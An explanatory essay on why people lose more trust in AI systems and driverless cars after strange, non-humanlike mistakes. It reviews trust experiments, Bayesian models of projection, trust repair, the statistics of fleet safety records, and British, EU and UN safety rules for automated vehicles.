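If people misjudge machines because they think of them as people, a less humanlike presentation might help. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by letting 117 participants assign 60 maths problems to a person or an AI. After each problem, participants learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems.

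About half of the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers. The others used a "black box" with no human features. At the end, everyone decided who should do a final set of problems of each kind. With Morgan, 34% gave the AI all of these problems, compared with 15% with the black box. The best policy was chosen by 55% of participants with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

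In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the number who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the number who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so for the second sample they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

The black box seems to have helped people learn an unfamiliar pattern of errors, partly by lowering their expectations at the start. It kept them from relying on the AI too much, but the experiment doesn't show that people forgive an absurd failure more easily when the machine looks less human. They may forgive it less easily. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which people's trust held up better after errors if an automated adviser seemed more human. A friendly name and voice might therefore keep people trusting a machine more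 than they should after it makes mistakes.

### From the laboratory to the road

The experiments make it likely that a driverless car loses more trust by driving into a coned-off lane than by misjudging a gap in traffic, if the harm is the same. They give little idea of how much more. Most participants were volunteers at a computer with a few cents at stake, and even the military operators only imagined the danger. A passenger risks being injured, which could make strange mistakes matter much more. But an injury might frighten people so much that they hardly care whether a human driver would have avoided it.

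People using an automated adviser also face a different decision from robotaxi passengers. They can reject one piece of advice and take the next, so the adviser can keep influencing them even if they don't trust it much. Passengers can't accept the car's steering and refuse its reading of the cones, so they have to decide whether to ride at all. The parents' choice between a chatbot and a list of articles is a closer comparison, but the parents could choose either without paying more or waiting longer, as someone who gives up robotaxis may have to.

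People also learn about cars in a less balanced way. Participants in these experiments saw both successes and failures, and in the diagram experiment they also saw the failure rate. Most people hear about robotaxis through news reports and videos, which are more likely to show a car trying to pass the police than one stopping correctly at junctions. Even passengers may not notice a car's most impressive successes, such as avoiding a crash that a human driver would have had. The maths experiment suggests that surprising successes can make up for surprising failures, but cars rarely get that benefit.

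Regular passengers are an exception, because they see many uneventful trips. Some participants in the experiment by Freel and colleagues said an early mistake put them off but later correct answers restored their trust, mainly when the stakes were low. After a hundred good rides, a passenger may disregard a report of a strange mistake that would deter someone who has never ridden in a robotaxi.

Researchers could test this directly by describing two crashes with the same injuries and the same overall safety record for the car. In one, a child runs out from behind a parked van too late for any driver to stop. In the other, the car hits someone standing in plain view behind a row of cones. Researchers could also describe the same crashes with a human at the wheel, to separate the effect of strangeness from algorithm aversion. To measure reliance as well as trust, they could let participants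 choose between a free robotaxi ride and a free ride with a human driver.

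## Why does a strange mistake weigh so much, and is that reasonable?

People treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of what else will go wrong. If a new bookkeeper can't add up a short column of figures, an employer will doubt the rest of the accounts, and with good reason. The experiments on trust suggest that people judge machines in much the same way, but a machine might fail at a short sum and still get the rest of the accounts right.

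### How an easy failure becomes evidence

Dreyfuss and Raux model this reasoning. An observer assumes that an agent, human or machine, has a single level of ability, θ, in a field such as mathematics, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer estimates the agent's ability from whether it succeeds or fails at a task.

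The model also assumes that easy failures separate able agents from weak ones better than hard failures do. If θ′ is the able agent's ability and θ the weak one's, this means that

(1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ)) rises with δ

The fraction divides the able agent's failure rate by the weak agent's. Able agents hardly ever fail easy tasks, so the ratio is close to zero for those. Nearly all agents fail very hard tasks, so the ratio approaches one. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints this condition the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the paper's predictions don't follow from the condition as printed.) Most modern school tests estimate pupils' ability with models of this kind.

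Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be able or weak. An able agent fails 1% of easy tasks and a weak one fails 20%. After one easy failure, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the agent is able = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

On hard tasks the able agent fails 40% of the time and the weak one 60%. One failure on a hard task therefore lowers the chance that the agent is the able one only from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 40%.

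Now suppose the agent is a machine whose failures have nothing to do with what people find hard. An able machine fails 10% of tasks of every kind, and a weak one fails 30%. Any failure should then lower the chance that the agent is an able machine to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%.

| Chance that the agent is able | After an easy failure | After a hard failure |
|---|---|---|
| If failures follow human difficulty | 5% | 40% |
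| If failures ignore human difficulty | 25% | 25% |

An observer who applies the human pattern to this machine judges it far too harshly after it fails an easy task and too leniently after it fails a hard one. The harsh judgment may lead the observer to reject an able machine in favor of an able person, even though the machine fails 10% of the time on an even mix of easy and hard tasks and the person fails 20.5%.

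Trust is also slow to return, because even weak agents usually succeed at easy tasks. After one failure at an easy task, an observer who assumes the human pattern needs to see about 14 easy successes in a row to get back to even odds, compared with five for an observer who uses the machine's true pattern.

Real observers may fall somewhere between these two patterns. In the model, they estimate how hard a task is for a machine by taking a weighted average:

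perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly someone projects human difficulty onto the machine. In the maths experiment, as problems got harder for humans, predictions about ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as predictions about a person. That could mean λ was well under 1, or that people thought ChatGPT was better at maths. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the two slopes were nearly the same, which fits the second explanation.

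The model can also explain reactions to odd answers if similarity takes the place of difficulty. A human adviser who discussed baby food when asked about car seats would have to be badly confused. The parenting chatbot matches questions to answers using its own measure of similarity, so the same reply from it is much weaker evidence of general incompetence. People can misjudge each other in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who takes a foreign speaker's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education.

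Projection can produce too much trust as well as too little. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that an observer who fully projects will end up using a machine for everything or for nothing, even after seeing many results, rather than only for the tasks it does better than people. If the machine beats people at hard tasks, the observer concludes that it has more ability and so must beat them at easy tasks too.

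### Expecting machines to be perfect, and to repeat themselves

Failures on easy tasks may also reduce trust because people expect machines to get easy things right every time. In the maths experiment, 43% of predictions about ChatGPT gave it a 100% chance of being right, compared with 14% of predictions about people. Anyone who was that sure has to change their mind after a single mistake.

*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) offers a fuller explanation based on the work of the psychologist Bernard Weiner. When something goes wrong, people ask whether the agent could have controlled the cause and whether that cause is likely to produce the same failure again. If the task was hard, they can put part of the blame on the task, but if it was easy, they can blame only the agent. Research cited in the paper also found that people expect a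 machine's failures to recur more than a person's, because they think a machine can't learn from its mistakes.

In the first experiment, 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a computer system. The system's forecasts were nearly perfect except in round six, when its forecast was off by more than 20%. Half the participants had read that the system was an "algorithm" that followed fixed rules, and the other half that it was an "AI" that learned from data, but both groups saw the same forecasts.

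After the error, trust averaged 57 out of 100 for the algorithm and 67 for the AI. It then recovered by about 1.6 points a round for the algorithm and 2.4 for the AI. People thought the algorithm was more likely than the AI to make a similar error again, and those who expected another error were less satisfied.

A second experiment, with 657 people, varied how hard the task seemed. Some participants forecast share prices and others forecast cryptocurrency prices, after reading that cryptocurrencies were much less stable. An error of almost 20% left trust at 63 for shares and 67 for cryptocurrencies.

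The differences are modest, and being 20% out on a student's grade is hardly a strange mistake. But they are good evidence that people lose less trust over the same error when they have a reason to think it won't happen again. A strange mistake may damage trust so much because it looks like a permanent gap in what the machine can do.

The word "AI" may reassure people more than it should. A system that changes can develop new faults as well as lose old ones. Waymo's cars developed one when a software release led them to drive past school buses.

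### Guessing where the next mistake will come

People may also forgive human mistakes more easily because they feel they know how other people think. Bonezzi and colleagues argued in 2022 that this feeling is partly an illusion. People can't see how someone else reaches a decision, so they imagine how they would have reached it themselves. They do this less readily with an algorithm.

If that is right, a machine's ordinary mistakes should bother people less than its strange ones, because people can easily imagine why they might misjudge a gap in traffic, but not why they might answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food. The parenting experiment fits this explanation and projection equally well.

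People may feel able to predict a machine's mistakes when they can't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to law.

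For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their expectations. By its estimates, a wrong answer changes them 46% of the time and a right answer 32%. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about color would make people doubt the model that gave it on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would hardly change their expectations. The projection model predicts this same pattern, which appears here in a much wider range of tasks than school maths.

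People's expectations were often wrong. Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, which made people more confident that it could judge right and wrong. It then failed to say who had done something clearly immoral, a person who stabbed someone in the heart or a person who took away a child's games for skipping school.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's estimated expectations matched the results. For users who would rely on an answer only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, although it was the most capable model. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap was very small: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392.

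It is more striking that all eight models scored 0.38 or 0.39. At this setting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would give a model about a 60% chance of success on questions it was going to fail. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures for current ones may differ.

### "I would have avoided that"

After a crash, people often imagine what they would have done at the wheel, and most drivers think highly of their own driving. Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* describes a survey of 3,000 Americans he ran with Iyad Rahwan and Azim Shariff. They asked roughly 1,000 of the respondents how many accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. Ninety-three percent thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver, and most thought accidents would fall by two-thirds or more.

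The survey also found that people want a driverless car to be at least as safe as they think their own driving is. Those who believed they were 70% to 95% safer than average wanted the car to eliminate about 90% of accidents.

Someone with that much confidence may think they would have avoided almost any crash. They are often wrong about ordinary crashes, because most drivers can't be far better than average, but they are probably right about a strange one, since almost any competent driver would have stayed out of a coned-off lane. They are wrong to conclude from this that they would be safer driving themselves, because the car may also prevent crashes they would have caused. Those crashes are easy to overlook because they never happen.

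This explanation is plausible, but the survey asked about driving skill in general and didn't test how people react to a particular crash. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) connects reactions to crashes with how capable people believe the cars to be. A crash seems inexcusable when the car watches every direction at once and never looks at a phone.

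Bonnefon also raises a question of fairness. Suppose driverless cars kill five people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed seven. Some of the five might have survived if they had been driving themselves. If the cars made the same mistakes as people but fewer of them, nearly all of the five would have been among the seven anyway. The stranger the cars' mistakes are, the more of their victims would have survived with human drivers. Two fewer people die either way, but the families of those victims still have grounds for complaint.

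### What apologies and explanations can repair

If people lose trust because they expect the same failure again, explaining the cause should help more than expressing regret. Several experiments support this. *Who's Sorry Now* (Fowler, Gill and colleagues, 2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots in a study of 162 people, who generally preferred the explanatory ones. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that fail repeatedly, cites research in which detailed explanations worked better than generic acknowledgements.

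In a 2026 experiment described by TU Dortmund, a German university, 261 people dealt with a conversational AI that appeared to fail. The AI then either tried to repair trust in a humanlike way or explained what had happened. Both approaches restored reported trust about equally well, but people who got an explanation were more likely to keep using the system. An apology may improve reported trust more than it increases people's willingness to keep using a machine.

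Candrian and Scherer report that, in a third experiment, people no longer reacted worse to the "algorithm" than to the "AI" when the system accounted for its error.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, reviews evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. It also cites work in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used simpler kinds of repair. People seem to treat a promise as a prediction about the machine and blame the machine when it is wrong. Waymo is in a similar position after its summer software remedy for closed lanes failed.

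*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with several failures in a row, where no kind of repair restored trust to its original level. It adds that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

The evidence on apologies is much less consistent. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't, and one in which it made things worse.

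Part of the disagreement is about whether a machine should blame itself. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) reports an investment game in which 193 people took advice from an AI that eventually let them down. Trust recovered better if the AI blamed itself when it seemed human, but blamed something else when it seemed like a machine. That makes sense if people think a machine's own faults are permanent. But *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites two other studies in which self-blame worked best after failures of logic or competence.

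The result may depend on what people think is behind the apology. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that some attempts to repair trust work better on people who believe a robot can have emotions or intentions.

None of these experiments compared apologies for strange mistakes with apologies for ordinary ones. The closest evidence is a finding, cited in *WSM-Aware HRI*, that failures of logic often damage trust more than other failures do, though humans can fail in this way too.

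An honest explanation of a strange mistake might even reduce trust further. A passenger who learns that glare hid a closure sign can expect trouble only when the sun is low, but if they learn that the car doesn't understand cones, they have a reason to worry about every set of roadworks.

### Strange errors are hard to supervise

Much of this distrust may be reasonable, particularly when someone has to check the machine's work. Suppose ten of a system's 1,000 decisions are wrong. If nine of the errors are among the 100 hardest decisions, a supervisor can catch those nine by checking just those 100. If the errors are scattered evenly, the supervisor has to check about 900 decisions to catch nine.

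Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can leave its user with more errors. In their example, one model can do arithmetic but no other mathematics, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who works out the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. But a user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may assume it can do everything. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

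The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but its user gets more wrong answers because nobody would guess the pattern of its abilities. Someone who distrusted it after one failure at single-variable calculus would be better off, as long as they kept using it for arithmetic.

A robotaxi passenger doesn't supervise the car, so this argument applies more to the company's engineers. They can't test every situation, and they will naturally concentrate on the ones that look difficult. A car that fails where driving looks easy may pass all their tests.

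### One fault in every car

A fleet of cars running the same software can also repeat one mistake in every car, which human drivers can't do. Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misunderstanding a new kind of road sign. On average one of them will, and there will almost never be more than five. If 1,000 cars instead share one program that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unable to read the sign, the average number of failures is still one, but either all the cars fail or none do.

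Even a small fault can matter on this scale. Bonnefon gives the example of a driver who leaves slightly too little room when passing cyclists. One person could drive like that for a lifetime without injuring anybody, but if tens of thousands of cars did it, the extra injuries would show up in the yearly accident figures.

Because the cars in a fleet share software, it is reasonable to judge them all by one car's mistake, in a way that it isn't reasonable to judge all human drivers by one drunk driver. When a Waymo car drives between the cones, we have reason to trust every other car with that software less. Shared software should also count in the fleet's favor, because a repair can reach every car and each car's safe miles are evidence about the others.

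### What an odd failure implies about unseen ones

A strange mistake may also be a sign of others that nobody has noticed yet. In 1953 I. J. Good published a statistical rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of cases so far that are the only one of their kind.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 failures. Twelve belong to two familiar kinds, and each of the other eight is unlike anything else on the list. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 8 in 20, or 40%. If all 20 had been misjudged gaps in traffic, the estimate would be close to zero.

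The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, so it is less reliable after a software update. The estimate also depends on which failures are counted as the same kind. Driving past a ramp-closure sign and driving between cones could be one kind or two. Even so, a list full of oddities is a good reason to expect more oddities, while a long list of similar errors is mainly a reason to expect more of those errors.

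### How many miles it takes to rule out a rare danger

A company could answer these worries by pointing to its safety record, but deaths are so rare that even a perfect record proves little until it is very long. Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rN). If that chance is below 5%, the true rate is probably lower than r. Setting it to exactly 5% gives

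rN = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/N

If no deaths occur in N miles, one can be 95% confident that the true death rate is below about 3/N per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, a figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* takes from RAND, an American research institute. To show that it does no worse, a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

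The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's 2025 study would have been far too few to show a death rate lower than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, the study could have ruled out only death rates above about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so studies of injury crashes can reach firm conclusions sooner.

*Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock behind these figures, said that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough. That is no longer true of the 275 million miles, which a fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 vehicles, would cover after about 61,000 miles per car.

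Showing that a fleet is clearly better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, or more than a million miles for each of those cars. The paper argues that this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo used a method that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and it proposes another method for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes.

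The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same. Companies change their software often, and strictly speaking each version is a new driver with no record. Most of what a car does probably carries over from one version to the next, so it would be too strict to ignore the earlier miles. But a release can introduce a strange new fault, and hundreds of millions of miles with the old software can't rule that out.

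A long record should also limit how much one strange mistake matters. Suppose a fleet has driven a billion miles and killed three people, and then kills a fourth in a way no human driver would have. Its rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. We can still be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.92, which is lower than the human rate. If a fleet with only 50 million miles has its first death, the true rate could be as high as 9.5, and people have good reason to look closely at what kind of mistake it was.

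### When distrust is a bias and when it is good inference

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how a machine works or what its developers trained it on, and assuming that it fails like a person lets them draw conclusions from a few examples. Learning about each kind of task separately would eventually be more accurate, but it might take so long that people would miss out on a useful tool.

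In the worked example, a perfectly rational observer who doesn't know how the machine works would still take a failure on an easy task more seriously than one on a hard task. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the machine's failures follow human difficulty or ignore it. The observer's estimate of the chance that the machine is able should then fall from 50% to 18% after a failure on an easy task, but only to 36% after a failure on a hard one.

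The machine's failure on an easy task should also raise, from 50% to 66%, the probability the observer gives to its failures being unrelated to how hard tasks are for humans. The observer should therefore be less sure of the machine's ability and of their own guesses about where it will fail next.

The reaction becomes a bias when people have better information and ignore it. Someone who knows a tool's success rate across thousands of similar tasks learns little from seeing it fail at an easy one. So the bidders in the diagram experiment, who knew the tool's failure rate, were sensible to give little weight to which diagrams it had failed on. The parents who rejected the chatbot had no such figure. They underestimated the chatbot, since most of its answers were very useful, but their guess was reasonable given what they had seen.

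It is also a bias to hold a mistake against a machine after good evidence that its developers have fixed the cause, or to compare the machine with an imaginary driver who never gets tired. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier observes that people treat deaths caused by computers differently from those caused by human drivers, and expects this to change as people get used to AI accidents. Until then, the distrust could lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry.

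Distrust can also be justified for one task but not for another. After the events of November 2026, people had good reason to refuse to ride in a Waymo through freeway roadworks, because the cars had repeatedly failed there and the company had no permanent fix. Someone who reacted to the same news by driving home exhausted through the city was probably making a mistake, because Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile there than human drivers do.

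## Do existing safety standards rule such mistakes out?

Existing safety rules cover many strange mistakes because the mistakes are illegal or dangerous rather than because they are strange. For example, a driverless car that enters a coned-off lane breaks traffic law and endangers road workers, so a regulator can act against it without asking whether a person would have done the same.

Some rules compare the total harm from automated cars with the harm from human drivers. Others compare the car with a careful driver, or test for a particular fault. A fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do but keeps entering closed lanes can easily pass the first kind of test and fail another.

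### Total harm

The broadest test is a positive risk balance, which a system passes if it causes less harm in total than the human activity it replaces. An influential version came from an ethics commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), concluded that governments should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks".

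A fleet that entered closed lanes could easily pass this test. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance, and the fleet injures 20, including three road workers in closed lanes. The balance is still strongly positive. Incidents in which the cars hit nobody wouldn't affect the balance.

The commission's 20 rules, which are ethical guidance rather than law, don't judge cars by the total alone. They put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and call for cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible. Under those rules, a company could hardly defend leaving a known fault in its cars by pointing to a good average. One rule makes automated driving justifiable only if attacks on the cars, including attacks that exploit weaknesses in their systems, don't do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport".

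RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has also warned the British government that "aggregate comparisons risk masking important differences". It says that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions, and that nobody yet knows how automated vehicles compare across these.

European Union law judges vehicles by their total risk, but adds other requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within set areas or along set routes. It is in force, and the Commission last amended it in March 2026. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles are free of unreasonable risk. The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. "Comparable situations" might allow a regulator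 to assess roadworks separately, but "overall" suggests adding all the risks together.

The same regulation requires vehicles to obey local traffic rules and to respond appropriately to roadworks, signs and police officers. A fleet that keeps driving between cones breaks these requirements even if its crash record is good. A car that fails only occasionally could still be approved, because it might handle every closure correctly during the tests.

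Behaviour the regulation requires can also be dangerous when a car's software misclassifies the situation. After a crash, the car must aim to stop and then come to rest in the safest possible place. Cruise's car in San Francisco, where the regulation does not apply, dragged a pedestrian while attempting a very similar manoeuvre, because its software had misclassified the crash.

The EU also limits how many such vehicles can be registered, to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the March amendment removed the limit for automated valet parking. For other uses, the cap reduces the number of cars that can make the same strange mistake, but it doesn't prevent the mistake.

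### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under other rules, regulators compare an automated vehicle with a reference driver, meaning a real or modelled human driver. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer overall with them than without them.

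These provisions were still not in force in August 2026, and ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the principles. The government published a draft in June. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the consultation ran until September 9 and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

The result depends heavily on which driver the standard uses for comparison. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that Britain's two law commissions considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. A fleet that rarely crashes but regularly enters closed lanes would probably beat the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It would do worse against a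 careful driver, who almost never enters a closed lane.

The draft principles would make this comparison stricter by requiring any data on human drivers to represent people who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such a driver is close to the attentive, competent person who is the best comparison for judging whether a mistake is strange.

Several of the ten principles would apply to the closed-lane fleet. Under them, vehicles should obey "any temporary restrictions such as roadworks or diversions", follow instructions from the emergency services, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. They should also behave in ways that other road users understand, which comes close to a rule against strange behaviour. But the department expects that some of what automated vehicles do "may look and feel different to a human", so a vehicle wouldn't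 fail just for behaving differently from a human driver.

The department chose to concentrate the draft on behaviour rather than set a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a company has met such a target, and crash figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver.

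Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for human learners so that they can assess automated vehicles. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles junctions and parked cars well will almost certainly also recognise a row of cones. Making the same inference about a machine is riskier because it projects human abilities onto the machine, which may fail on a case that nobody thought worth testing.

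If Parliament approves the principles as drafted, a fleet that repeatedly enters closed lanes would clearly fall short of them. It is less clear how officials would treat a fleet that does so once in a million miles, because under the Act a vehicle travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, and neither the Act nor the draft sets a numerical limit.

### When another car cuts in

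International rules have gone further by expressing the standard of a careful driver as a calculation. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) was written by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply. In force since January 2021, it covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while a driver stays ready to take over. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

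Under the regulation, a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes how quickly a "competent and careful" driver would brake in three situations, including one where a car in the next lane suddenly cuts in ahead.

Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the car that cuts in. The modelled driver notices nothing until the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. After that, the gap between the two cars shrinks as follows:

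| What the modelled driver does | Time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Brakes harder and harder, up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes at full strength until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |

The driver needs a gap of about 21 metres in all. If the gap is 25 metres when the other car begins to cut in, the modelled driver avoids a collision, so an automated car that crashes has failed to prevent a preventable one. If the gap is only 15 metres, the modelled driver crashes too, and the model classes the collision as unpreventable. (The calculation assumes that the other car keeps a steady speed. The modelled driver can only brake, not steer.)

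Later versions of the regulation include a second model, which predicts where the other car is heading and brakes gently if it detects a possible conflict. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. For each near-crash, they removed the human driver's braking and simulated what each model would have done instead.

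The first model braked in 34 incidents. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and its median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three incidents. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 incidents, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

The three crashes are the more worrying result, because they mean that an automated car can be excused under the first model for a collision that an ordinary person avoided. The people in the sample weren't exceptional drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average, or worse, than to careful and competent. The sample favours the humans slightly because it leaves out the incidents in which they crashed, but there were only three of those among the 685 the researchers started from.

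The second model may err in the other direction, by starting to brake at a slight wobble that any sensible driver would ignore. It could then avoid a crash that no person could have avoided, and the automated car would have to match it. A reference driver can therefore make errors unlike a human's.

Even a perfect model of how a careful driver brakes wouldn't help much when an automated car drives into a closed lane. The model could show whether a careful driver would have stopped in time for a worker standing behind the cones, but a careful driver would never have been there. Such models are best suited to emergencies that somebody else creates, and many strange mistakes begin with the automated car.

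Regulation 157 relies on more than these models. Its original text also requires a manufacturer to show, both overall and in "each of the safety relevant scenarios", that its system won't increase risk. If roadworks are one of these scenarios, a good record elsewhere can't make up for a bad one there. The regulation's test annex lists construction zones and people directing traffic among further situations to check.

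A lane-keeping system could satisfy those checks by recognising roadworks and handing control back to the driver. The regulation doesn't cover robotaxis, which have no driver to take over.

### Safety cases and the new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the countries in the underlying agreement have six months from July 30, 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). They will adopt it unless more than a fifth of them object. The other is a global technical regulation for countries with different approval systems, including the United States. Those countries still have to write it into their own law.

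The new rules use the same reference driver as the older ones, but give manufacturers much more freedom in how they make the comparison. The British consultation quotes Regulation 185 as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers have to show this with a safety case instead of passing a fixed set of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the American law firm Sidley, notes that there is no single number the vehicle has to reach.

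So whether this would stop a fleet that enters closed lanes depends on the manufacturer's argument and on who checks it. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept" and doesn't presume that any one method of comparison is better than another. A manufacturer that argues mainly from crash rates might barely mention closed lanes, but if it argues from a list of behaviours, an assessor can ask how the car recognises cones and what happens when it doesn't.

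SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering body, would treat a shortcoming as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how much harm it could do. This is sensible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but harder to apply to a strange mistake, because the company may have seen it only a few times and may not know what triggers it.

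Safety cases do have one advantage over fixed tests, which is that a company can revise its safety case when something unexpected happens. A test designed before the cars are on the road can include only the failures its designers imagined. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new UN rules rely more on company safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. If companies report strange mistakes promptly, regulators could act on them before they become common.

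UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. It lists many hazards and common oversights for developers to address in their safety case, and calls for them to keep checking the case against what happens on the road. This might well lead a developer to consider temporary lane closures. But UL 4600 doesn't limit how often a car may enter one, and a developer who has considered a hazard may still underestimate it.

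### What a court would ask

Liability law can compare a driver with a reasonable person more directly. If a human driver carelessly enters a closed lane and hits a worker, the worker can usually sue for negligence, arguing that a reasonable driver would have stayed out. In Britain, the legal benchmark for human drivers is already "careful and competent", according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

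A claim over a driverless car is more likely to concern the product. The German ethics commission said that liability should follow the same principles as for other products, including a duty on manufacturers or operators to monitor the systems they have delivered and improve them where reasonable. Product liability doesn't always involve a comparison with a human driver. Courts in California, for example, can ask whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

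A company whose car drove past a row of cones and hit someone would do badly on the first question, because almost any consumer would expect the car to stay out of the coned-off area. Courts tend to prefer the second question when the technology is complicated, which would give the company more room to argue that a safer design wasn't practical. Even then, the lives its cars had saved elsewhere wouldn't defeat the claim, since the court would be deciding what the company owed one injured person.

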